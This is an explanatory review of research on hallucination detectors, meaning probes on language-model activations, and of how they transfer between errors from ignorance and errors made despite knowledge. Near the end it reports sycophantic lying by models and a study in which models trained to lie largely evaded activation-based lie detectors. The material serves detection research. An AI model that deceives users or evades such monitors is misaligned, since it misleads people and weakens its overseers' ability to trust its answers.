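# Transfer of hallucination detectors between errors from ignorance and errors made despite knowledge

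## Two kinds of wrong answer and how a detector reads activations

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state false things as fluently as true ones, and researchers call these wrong answers hallucinations. One way to catch them is to train a small classifier, called a hallucination detector, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The detector learns from labelled examples which patterns of activations go with wrong answers, so what it learns depends on the wrong answers in its training examples. These come about in at least two ways. The model may lack the fact, or it may hold the fact and give it correctly under one prompt (the text put to the model) but get it wrong under another. Researchers have mostly trained detectors on a mix of the two. If the two kinds of error produce different patterns of activations,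 a detector trained on errors from ignorance could miss errors made despite knowledge, and a good average score would hide the gap. Most of the evidence comes from short factual questions put to open models (those whose weights anyone can download) with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, can get the national animal of Greenland wrong even though it has the information to answer correctly. After three solved example questions, it answers "polar bear", which is the correct answer in the quiz dataset TriviaQA. After one solved example and an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answers "Arctic fox". *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) reports both answers and labels the error HK+, a hallucination with knowledge. In an HK− error, the model lacks the information for a correct answer.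 *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates ignorance with the unfinished sentence "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". A model that has learned nothing about anyone by that name may still complete it, for instance with "Portland".

Some HK− errors reflect partial knowledge rather than such a blind guess. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, names Roy Keane as Manchester United's longest-serving captain, while the dataset's answer is Bryan Robson. The model lacks this fact but has plainly learned something about the subject, since Keane did captain the club.

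The two kinds of error need different remedies. Simhi and colleagues argue that a model that lacks the fact should consult an outside source or decline to answer, while one that has it may need only a better prompt or an intervention in its computation.

### The six-answer test

There is no direct way to look up which facts a model knows, so the labels are based on its behaviour. Simhi and colleagues have the model answer each question six times. One answer is greedy, meaning that the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). The other five are random samples at temperature 0.5, so the model occasionally picks less probable tokens. Each prompt opens with three solved examples, each answer is at most five tokens long, and an answer counts as correct if it contains the recorded answer exactly. A fact counts as known if all six answers are correct and as unknown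 if none are, in which case the error is labelled HK−. They then ask the model the known questions again with a changed prompt, which may be anything from a plea for accuracy to a series of false examples. A wrong answer at this stage is an HK+ error, and a right one joins the set of factually correct answers.

Questions with one to five correct answers are discarded. In *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B got 66.0% of TriviaQA questions right every time and 30.6% wrong every time, which leaves 3.4% in the middle. On Natural Questions, another standard set of factual questions, the shares were 30.8%, 64.4% and 4.8%. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) describes an in-between state in which the right answer is one of a few candidates and the model does not clearly favor it. Discarding such cases removes little data,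 but it makes the two kinds of wrong answer look more distinct in an experiment than they would in use, where a detector must also handle half-known facts.

The labels are fairly stable. Simhi and colleagues varied the solved examples in the prompt, the temperature, the number of samples and the answer length on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, and the labels agreed on average 92% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. Agreement fell to about 80% when the prompt had no solved examples. Exact matching also introduced few errors. *HACK* reports a manual check of forty answers labeled as hallucinations, only one of which was a correct answer in different words.

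Stable labels can still be wrong about what the model knows. The test's weak point is its assumption that a model that never gives the correct answer does not know it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models and trained a classifier on the models' activations to rank candidate answers. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts, so a test with six attempts would attribute all of these errors to ignorance.

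Other tests define knowledge differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts knowledge as accessible if the model responds correctly under any tested condition, a looser requirement than six correct answers to one prompt. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, label whole entities, such as a film or a basketball player, rather than facts. They count an entity as known if the model gets at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it gets all of them wrong, and they too discard the entities in between.

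The choice of test matters more for larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when shown the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. By that measure, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encode 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but without intermediate reasoning, frontier models cannot recall 25% to 33% of the facts when asked in other ways. The six-answer test would probably class many of those failures as ignorance. "HK−" is therefore best read as "never correct under this test", and a detector's score on HK− errors covers mostly, but not only, errors from ignorance.

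### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in each list, partly by drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In Llama-3.3-70B it has 8,192 numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in 8,192-dimensional space. The experimenter chooses which token and layer to read, and the choice affects the result. Simhi and colleagues mostly read the last token of the answer, by which point the answer is fixed.

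A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. The weights define a direction in the space, and points further along that direction score higher. Training picks weights that give wrong answers high scores and right answers low ones. Simhi and colleagues take 1,000 examples of each label where available, train on 70% of them and test on the rest. They use a linear support vector machine, a standard method for finding a flat boundary between two groups of points. The probe leaves the model unchanged. It can find only differences that a flat boundary picks up, so a failed probe does not prove that the activations carry no information.

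AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random wrong answer scores above a random right one. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three right answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC well under 0.5 means the probe tends to score right answers above wrong ones. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it needs no cut-off between "flag" and "pass". Accuracy, which Simhi and colleagues report instead, does need one, and the two measures are not interchangeable.

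### Transfer as a table of four scores

To measure transfer, researchers train a separate probe on each kind of error and test each probe on both kinds. The task is to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones in both training and testing.

| | Tested on HK− errors | Tested on HK+ errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on HK− errors** | own score for HK− | transfer from HK− to HK+ |
| **Trained on HK+ errors** | transfer from HK+ to HK− | own score for HK+ |

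The relevant comparison is within a column, where the test answers stay the same and only the training changes. Comparing results across a row mixes the effect of changing the error type with the difficulty of detecting the new type.

The choice of correct answers also affects what a probe learns. In the six-answer scheme, they all come from questions whose answers the model knows. HK+ errors do too, so a probe that separates them from correct answers has to detect something about the error itself. HK− errors differ from correct answers both in being wrong and in coming from questions whose answers the model doesn't know. A probe can therefore score well on HK− errors just by detecting unfamiliar questions, which would not help it detect HK+ errors. The prompts also have to match, because if the errors came from one style of prompt and the correct answers from another, the probe could separate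 the prompts without detecting anything about the errors.

### A toy model

A simple geometric model shows what we can and cannot infer from the four scores. Suppose the hidden states of right answers are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, and those of wrong answers have the same distribution around a centre d standard deviations away. The probe's direction makes an angle t with the line from the centre of the right answers to the centre of the wrong ones.

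Projected onto the probe's direction, each cloud becomes a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the gap between the two peaks is d cos t. Now draw one wrong and one right answer at random and subtract the right score from the wrong one. The difference has mean d cos t and, since the two variances add, standard deviation √2. The chance that it is positive is the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d cos t / √2)

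Here Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The same formula is used in medicine. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of diagnostic tests, gives a version that allows the sick and healthy groups to have different spreads.

When d = 2.1, a probe that points along the line between the centres has an AUROC of about 0.93. The AUROC falls to 0.77 when the probe is 60 degrees off that line, and to 0.5, which is chance, at 90 degrees. If the cut-off is set so that the detector wrongly flags 10% of right answers, it catches 79% of wrong answers at 0 degrees, 41% at 60 degrees and 10% at 90 degrees.

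Suppose a probe trained on HK− errors scores 0.93 on HK− errors and only 0.77 on HK+ errors. The HK+ errors could lie in a direction 60 degrees away from the HK− errors, or they could lie in the same direction but half as far out. Both would give the same score, because cos t and d enter the formula only as a product, and turning by 60 degrees halves that product just as halving d does.

| Probe and test | Different direction (d = 2.1 for both, 60° apart) | Same direction, weaker signal (d = 1.05 for HK+) |
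|---|---|---|
| Trained on HK−, tested on HK− | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Trained on HK−, tested on HK+ | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Trained on HK+, tested on HK+ | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Trained on HK+, tested on HK− | 0.77 | 0.93 |

An experimenter who trains only on HK− errors sees only the top two rows and cannot tell the cases apart. The HK+ probe's score in the third row distinguishes them. If the HK+ probe reaches 0.93 where the HK− probe reached 0.77, transfer is poor and new training data would help. If the HK+ probe also reaches only 0.77, the HK− probe has transferred perfectly, and the errors are hard to detect with a linear probe at that layer and token.

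Such weak signals do occur. Cheang and colleagues divided errors into two groups by how far the answer depends on learned associations with the subject of the question, then trained a separate probe for each group on the last-token states of Llama-3-8B. The probe for errors with little such dependence scored 0.93. The probe for associated hallucinations, the errors driven by a strong association, scored 0.69 on those errors. In the toy model, these scores correspond to d values of 2.1 and 0.7. If someone had tested only the first probe on associated hallucinations and got 0.69, the result would have looked like a failure of transfer, with an angle of about 70 degrees, even though a probe trained on those errors did no better.

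The own score is limited by the probe's training set, and HK+ errors are scarce. When the prompt asked for truthful answers, Llama-3.1-8B made them on about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it knew, or about 840 errors, compared with 7,356 HK− errors. A probe trained on too few examples may score lower than the activations allow, which would make a transferred probe look better by comparison than it should.

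Real clouds are not round either. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gives the general formula: AUROC = Φ(SNR / √2), where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the gap between the centres divided by the spread of the clouds, both measured along the probe's direction. For round clouds, the SNR reduces to d cos t. For stretched clouds, the best direction no longer runs from centre to centre, because leaning away from dimensions in which the answers scatter widely raises the SNR.

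The angle between two probes can be a poor guide to transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one dataset of true and false statements and tested them on others, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. The hidden states varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so two probes could differ widely in weights that hardly affected their scores. The ordinary cosine between probes accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer scores, while a cosine that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it accounted for 98%. Two nearly perpendicular probes may therefore transfer quite well, so measured transfer scores should take precedence over the angle.

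In the same experiments, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements went against what the user expected and counted as the lies. A probe trained on these reversed cases got an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, far below chance. In the toy model, a score below chance means an angle of more than 90 degrees. A probe trained on all the datasets together still did well on every one of them, which is also possible in the toy model. If HK− and HK+ errors lie at right angles, each 2.1 standard deviations from the right answers, a probe trained on one kind scores 0.5 on the other, but a probe pointing halfway between them scores 0.85 on both.

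## The search for a single truthfulness signal, 2023 to 2024

The first researchers who trained classifiers to read truth from hidden states wanted to know whether a model has one general truth signal, which a classifier could learn from statements about cities and then use on statements about animals. They did not sort errors by cause. If such a signal existed, the cause of an error might hardly matter, because the signal would distinguish every false answer in the same way.

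### Classifiers for true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, reasoned that a model needs some record of whether a sentence is true in order to predict the next one. For instance, a correction is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth". Their examples of why a model might still write a falsehood include both errors made despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. A model generates one token at a time, so it can write "Pluto is the smallest" and then have no easy way to finish the sentence correctly. It can also begin "Tiztoutine has a population of", about a town in Morocco, without knowing the figure. Their experiments did not separate the two kinds of error.

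Azaria and Mitchell's dataset has 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took true statements from tables, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by substituting the value from another row. The dataset is generic, meaning that its errors were written in advance rather than made by the model. Later researchers directly examined the difference between such errors and a model's own. The classifier was a small neural network that took the model's hidden state at the end of each statement as input. To measure transfer, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

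With Llama-2-7B, the classifier's average accuracy at the best layer was 83%, ranging from 69% on elements to 92% on cities. With OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, the average was 71%. Guessing would give 50%, and asking OPT-6.7B for a verdict after a few solved examples gave about 54%. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that accuracy differed between topics because the models had read more about cities and companies than about elements, which would mean the classifier was weakest where the model knew least.

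Azaria and Mitchell also tested the classifier on 245 statements generated by OPT-6.7B. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. The classifier labelled about 70% of the statements true, when just under half were. A better cut-off raised accuracy at the best layer to 71%, which matches the average across the six topics, so much of the shortfall came from the cut-off. But 71% is still well below the 81% for cities and companies, the topics they had expected the generated statements to resemble.

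### The negation problem

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier on a larger model, LLaMA-30B, and added the word "not" to the test statements. On scientific facts, accuracy dropped from 81–83% to 37–41%. Half of the negated statements were true, so this was worse than chance. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53–60%.

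They compared the result to an image classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which labels a cow on a beach a camel. A probe can likewise learn some property that coincides with truth in its training data, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". More data cannot rule out all of these properties, because researchers can only train on statements whose truth they can establish themselves. Levinstein and Herrmann added a second objection, using the example of a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can predict well by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle does not believe those predictions. In the same way, a probe may extract accurate information that the model does not use.

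In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) offered a partial answer. They wrote simple statements that Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters very likely knew to be true or false, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", comparisons of two numbers, and translations of Spanish words. They included negated versions from the start. Their main probe, the mass-mean probe, uses the line between centres from the toy model above. It subtracts the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones, then scores a new statement by how far its hidden state lies along the resulting direction.

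In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false city statements was nearly perpendicular to the one for their negations at a middle layer. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in that model, but the two kinds of statement shared a direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark suggested that a probe can pick up both truth and close association, the link between names that often occur together.

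This can make a probe rank false statements above true ones. Suppose truth moves a hidden state by 1 along one axis and association moves it by 2 along another. "Paris is in France" then sits at (1, 2) and "Paris is in Japan" at (−1, −2). A mass-mean probe trained on these two statements points along (1, 2) and scores them 5 and −5. "Paris is not in France" is false but has the strong association, so it sits at (−1, 2) and scores 3, while the true "Paris is not in Japan" scores −3. If the training data include all four statements, the association cancels out, and the probe points along (1, 0) and scores both true statements above both false ones.

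Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were only measuring how probable a text was. A probe trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets, especially those where true statements tend to be improbable.

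They then shifted the model's hidden states along the probe's direction to see whether this changed which statements the model judged true. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements just like true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for making false statements seem true and 0.97 for the reverse. This suggests that the model uses the direction, which bears on the example of the uncle. But the direction from likely and unlikely text also scored 0.70 and 0.54, so a direction can change the model's judgments without representing truth.

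The reply to Levinstein and Herrmann is therefore incomplete. Probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, but suitable training data can largely fix this. Levinstein and Herrmann's own attempt at such a fix mostly failed, but they used a nonlinear classifier and tried only three late layers (the 52nd, 56th and 60th of 60), while Marks and Tegmark used linear probes on earlier layers. The conceptual objection still stands, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data cannot separate truth from "commonly believed". Cheang and colleagues later argued that hidden states track recall rather than truth. This matters for hallucination detection because a probe that relies on association would tend to accept a wrong answer that a strong association produced. These experiments also could not test for errors from ignorance, because Marks and Tegmark chose facts that the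 models were likely to know.

### Reading the answer itself

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, moved from prepared statements to errors in models' own answers. They used Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and the instruction-tuned versions of both. The models answered questions from ten datasets in free text, so the researchers had to choose which token to read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues called these the exact answer tokens and used a language model to find them where simple matching failed.

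On TriviaQA, a linear probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last generated token and 0.85 at the last exact answer token. On arithmetic problems the scores were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.92. The signal was strong just after the question, faded as the model wrote its opening words, and peaked at the answer. Orgad and colleagues think the early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. It cannot show whether a particular answer is right, because the hidden state at the end of the question is the same whichever answer follows. The last generated token often comes after the answer, when the model is writing about something else, such as how iconic a city is.

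The gain was smaller with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, where moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised the AUROC only from 0.81 to 0.83. For the original Mistral-7B, using the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens gave an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.84 for the probe. On trivia questions, a probe may therefore add little to what the model's output probabilities already indicate.

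### Transfer across ten datasets

Orgad and colleagues next trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, which seemed to support a general signal. They then compared each score with a baseline that needs no training, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning it into a probability. The table shows this baseline for Mistral-7B-Instruct, next to the score of a probe trained and tested on the same dataset.

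| Dataset | Task | Probe's own score | Logit baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | factual recall | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA | factual recall in several steps | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Movies | who played a role | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Winobias | whom a pronoun refers to, with gender stereotypes | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Winogrande | whom or what a pronoun refers to | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| NLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.93 | 0.54 |
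| Math | arithmetic problems | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| IMDB | sentiment of film reviews | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA with context | answering from supplied documents | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Natural Questions with context | answering from a supplied page | 0.86 | 0.69 |

Probes trained on one dataset rarely beat the baseline on another. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that require similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, which require factual recall, and among Winobias, Winogrande and NLI, which require common sense. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms and no universal one, though they could not explain why probes transferred from TriviaQA to arithmetic but less well in the other direction.

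Two choices in the experiment favoured transfer, which strengthens the negative result. The team used the token and layer that worked best for the test dataset, and it counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 because a reversed signal is still informative. A detector in use would not have these advantages. Poor transfer is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. As in the toy model, two directions can be perpendicular while a third works for both kinds of error, and Orgad and colleagues suggest that training on diverse datasets might help.

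### Errors sorted by repeated sampling

In the same paper, Orgad and colleagues sorted errors within a single dataset, TriviaQA. They sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and defined five classes of error by the pattern of answers. The classes can overlap, and together they cover 96% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors. For each class, they trained a separate probe on the hidden state of the model's greedy answer to distinguish that class from all the others.

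| Class | Pattern in 30 samples | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | declines in at least half | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | right in at least half | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | the same wrong answer in at least half | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | one right and one wrong answer, each at least 5 times and at similar rates | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | more than 10 different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

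The probes easily recognised questions to which the model gave many different answers. When asked who wrote the novel *The Kill List*, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave more than twenty different names, and gave the correct one, Frederick Forsyth, once. The probes did much worse on consistent errors. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" once. This weakness may be limited to factual questions, since the scores for consistent errors were 0.79–0.90 on Winobias and 0.69–0.91 on arithmetic.

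These classes only approximate a division by cause, because they mainly reflect how stable an answer is. Orgad and colleagues split the consistently incorrect answers and the many-answer cases by whether the correct answer ever appeared, but the scores above combine the two subgroups. A model that repeats a falsehood because it never learned the fact therefore falls into the same class as one that gives the right answer in 10 samples out of 30.

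Another experiment suggests that some of these errors occur despite knowledge. Orgad and colleagues used the error-detection probe to choose among the 30 sampled answers. Accuracy rose by as much as 30 to 40 points in some classes, including questions with two competing answers and questions the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right. In those cases, the correct answer could be identified more reliably from the hidden states than from the model's output.

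### Why transfer between tasks is a different question

When a probe trained on TriviaQA fails on Winobias, the questions, the kind of answer and the skill required have all changed. The cause of the errors also changes, and the experiment did not control for it. Many TriviaQA errors come from missing facts, but a Winobias sentence contains everything needed to work out the pronoun, so errors there can hardly have that cause. This difference could explain part of the failure to transfer, but the experiment does not show how much.

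Good transfer is just as ambiguous, because TriviaQA and HotpotQA both contain errors from ignorance and errors made despite knowledge. A probe could transfer well between them by detecting only the more common kind. When both kinds are compared against the same correct answers, the AUROC for mixed errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. If nine errors in ten come from ignorance and the probe scores 0.93 on those but 0.60 on the rest, its overall score is 0.90. Keeping the dataset and prompts fixed and changing only the cause of the training errors, as in the table of four scores, would resolve the ambiguity.

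### A repair through the prompt

Most proposals for better transfer involve collecting more varied training data, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) changed the prompt in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*. Their method, PRISM, puts each statement inside a question, "Does the statement '[statement]' accurately reflect the truth?", and uses the hidden state at the end of that question. The idea is that asking the model to judge the statement makes information about truth more prominent in the hidden state and less mixed with details of the topic.

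They trained each detector on one of Azaria and Mitchell's six topics and tested it on the other five. The table gives average accuracy at the final layer of two Llama-2 chat models.

| Detector | Llama-2-7B, plain | Llama-2-7B, with question | Llama-2-13B, plain | Llama-2-13B, with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's network | 66% | 77% | 69% | 80% |
| Mass-mean probe | 56% | 75% | 55% | 79% |

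With a similar question, the directions for different topics also moved closer together, and the cosine between the animal and city directions rose from 0.44 to 0.80. The team chose the wording using labelled data from all six topics, which is a slight leak from the test data. This probably matters little, because all ten wordings they tried with the smaller model raised the mass-mean probe to at least 69%.

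When Zhang and colleagues trained the network only on affirmative statements, its accuracy on negated ones also rose, from 49% to 73% with the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on statements joined by "or" rose only from 50% to 53%. They also tested the network on the model's own answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its AUROC rose from 0.64–0.67 to 0.69–0.72, depending on how strictly they graded the answers.

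The method has the model assess a finished statement in a second pass, which may draw on information the model did not use when writing the answer. That could help detect errors made despite knowledge. It seems less promising where the model lacks the fact, since the question supplies no new information. Zhang and colleagues did not separate their results by cause of error.

### One direction or many, 2025 and 2026

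The disagreement continued after 2024. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) calls the geometries of different tasks "irreconcilable". Probes trained on different tasks pointed in dissimilar directions, and those trained to rely on few features had few features in common. Combining several probes did not produce reliable transfer either. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had more mixed results. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), it found that truth directions transferred well to simple logical transformations of statements but less well to harder datasets such as TriviaQA.

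Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed one way a general truth direction could arise. They trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so knowing whether the text so far is true helps to predict what follows. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly. If large models learn in the same way, the truth signal depends on memorised facts and would be weak where the model is ignorant.

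The strongest evidence that both sides are partly right comes from Ying and colleagues, whose reversed probes appeared in the previous section. They found both general truth directions and directions specific to one dataset. They studied five types of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others. The team also trained a probe on all the datasets together, removed its direction from the hidden states and trained another, repeating this several times. The first few directions each worked across all the datasets. After removing four general directions, they could still train an accurate probe on a single dataset, but it did little better than chance on the rest.

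One of their datasets contains examples close to errors made despite knowledge. The model first answered a science or mathematics question on its own. It then saw the same question from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a different answer, and in some cases it switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on the five types of truth detected this sycophantic lying barely better than chance. A probe trained on four of the types scored 0.74 in the base model, before the training that turns it into a chat assistant, and 0.62 in the chat version. These lies only loosely match HK+ errors, because Ying and colleagues labelled an answer a lie when the model abandoned its first answer, even if the first answer was wrong. Even so, the result shows that a probe can work across many subjects and still miss falsehoods that arise in a different way.

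Deliberate falsehood poses a similar problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 models to lie and used the models' written reasoning to verify that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt asked for the lie, but the paper reports that every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse when the models had been trained to lie.

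By late 2026, the evidence favours a general direction that researchers can find with sufficiently varied training data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* cites a 2024 result in which transfer between tasks improved once training covered more than 40 datasets, and adds task difficulty as a further limit on transfer. But Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on labelled examples of every kind of falsehood they tested it on. It is less certain whether varied training also helps a probe detect kinds of falsehood absent from its training data, and none of these experiments distinguished between errors from ignorance and errors made despite knowledge.

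## Missing facts and failed retrieval inside the model, 2024 to 2025

Some researchers looked for a truth signal in the hidden states at the end of a statement or an answer. Others traced how the model produces an answer, layer by layer, to find the step that fails. If a missing fact and a failed retrieval disrupt different steps, they may leave different traces in the hidden states.

### How a model recalls a fact

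Each layer of a transformer, the design behind current language models, has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced the role of both parts in recalling facts in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The study used about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". It found that recall took three steps.

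In the first step, early MLPs add related information to the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name. Geva and colleagues call this enrichment. They read the hidden state with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer as if it were the last and ranks the possible next tokens. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 include "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off the early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

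In the second step, attention carries the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. In the third step, attention in the middle and upper layers uses the relation to extract the answer from the enriched subject. Blocking the last token's access to the subject in those layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so extraction has to select it over many higher-ranked candidates.

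The account fits most recall, but not all. In GPT-2, the answer was the top token in the attention output of at least one layer for 68% of prompts, and in the MLP output for 31%. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds that factual associations lie more in attention in models based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

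If a fact is missing from the weights, enrichment cannot supply it, and the later steps cannot extract it. A model whose weights contain the fact can still fail to recall it, lose information about the relation or extract a competing answer. Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so they did not test where errors arise.

### Enrichment failures and extraction failures

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, applied this account to wrong answers. They took about 80,000 fill-in prompts from ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts in varied wordings, and ran them through three models. For each error, they used the logit lens on the MLP outputs at the subject's last token to look for the correct answer. They classed the error as an enrichment failure if the correct answer did not reach the top 1% of the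 vocabulary in any layer (the top 320 tokens in Llama-2), and as an extraction failure if it did.

| Model | Prompts answered correctly | Errors from enrichment | Errors from extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50% | 22% | 78% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-J | 27% | 67% | 33% |

They then tested the division causally. They added random noise to the subject's tokens, kept the cases in which the noise made the model prefer the correct answer, and swapped single MLP or attention outputs between the noisy and original runs. The outputs with the largest effect came from lower-layer MLPs in enrichment failures and from upper-layer attention in extraction failures. Noise corrected extraction failures in 55% of attempts, compared with 14% for enrichment failures, as one would expect if the correct answer was already close to being the model's preferred one. The subjects of extraction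 failures tended to be strongly associated with the wrong answer.

Uncertainty did not clearly separate the two groups. Yu and colleagues describe the model as less certain in enrichment failures, but in their data it was slightly more certain on average, with an entropy (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability) of 4.54, compared with 4.76 in extraction failures.

The rule is too lenient to equate enrichment failures with HK− errors and extraction failures with HK+ errors. If the correct answer's rank were random and independent in each of 32 layers, it would reach the top 1% at least once in about 27% of cases (1 − 0.99³²). Real layers are not independent, but a common answer such as "English" could rank high for many subjects even if the model had not learned the particular fact. Some extraction failures may therefore be errors from ignorance. Yu and colleagues did not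 check whether the model could answer the same question correctly under another prompt.

Behavioural evidence supports a distinction between storing and retrieving facts. In Wikipedia-based tests by Calderon and colleagues, the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) had not encoded 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the largest (27 billion). As model size increased, a larger share of the remaining errors came from failed recall. In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

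### The answer's probability across layers

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, studied only facts for which they had evidence that the model knew them. They wrote several wordings for each fact, more than 30,000 prompts in all, and selected facts that Llama-2-7B-chat got right in one wording and wrong in another. For example, the model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but when asked "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information provided. This selection rule is close to the definition of an HK+ error, but it requires only one correct greedy answer instead of six correct answers.

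The team applied the logit lens to the prompt's last token in every layer. When the model answered correctly, the correct answer ranked first in 78% of cases at the layer where this happened most often. When the model held the fact but answered wrongly, the figure was 31%. In some of that 31%, the correct answer appeared around the layers where recall normally happens, but later layers suppressed it.

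Measured with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, the curves for the answers the model actually gave also differed. Correct answers typically jumped in probability around layer 20 of 32, while wrong answers tended to build up from the early layers without a clear jump.

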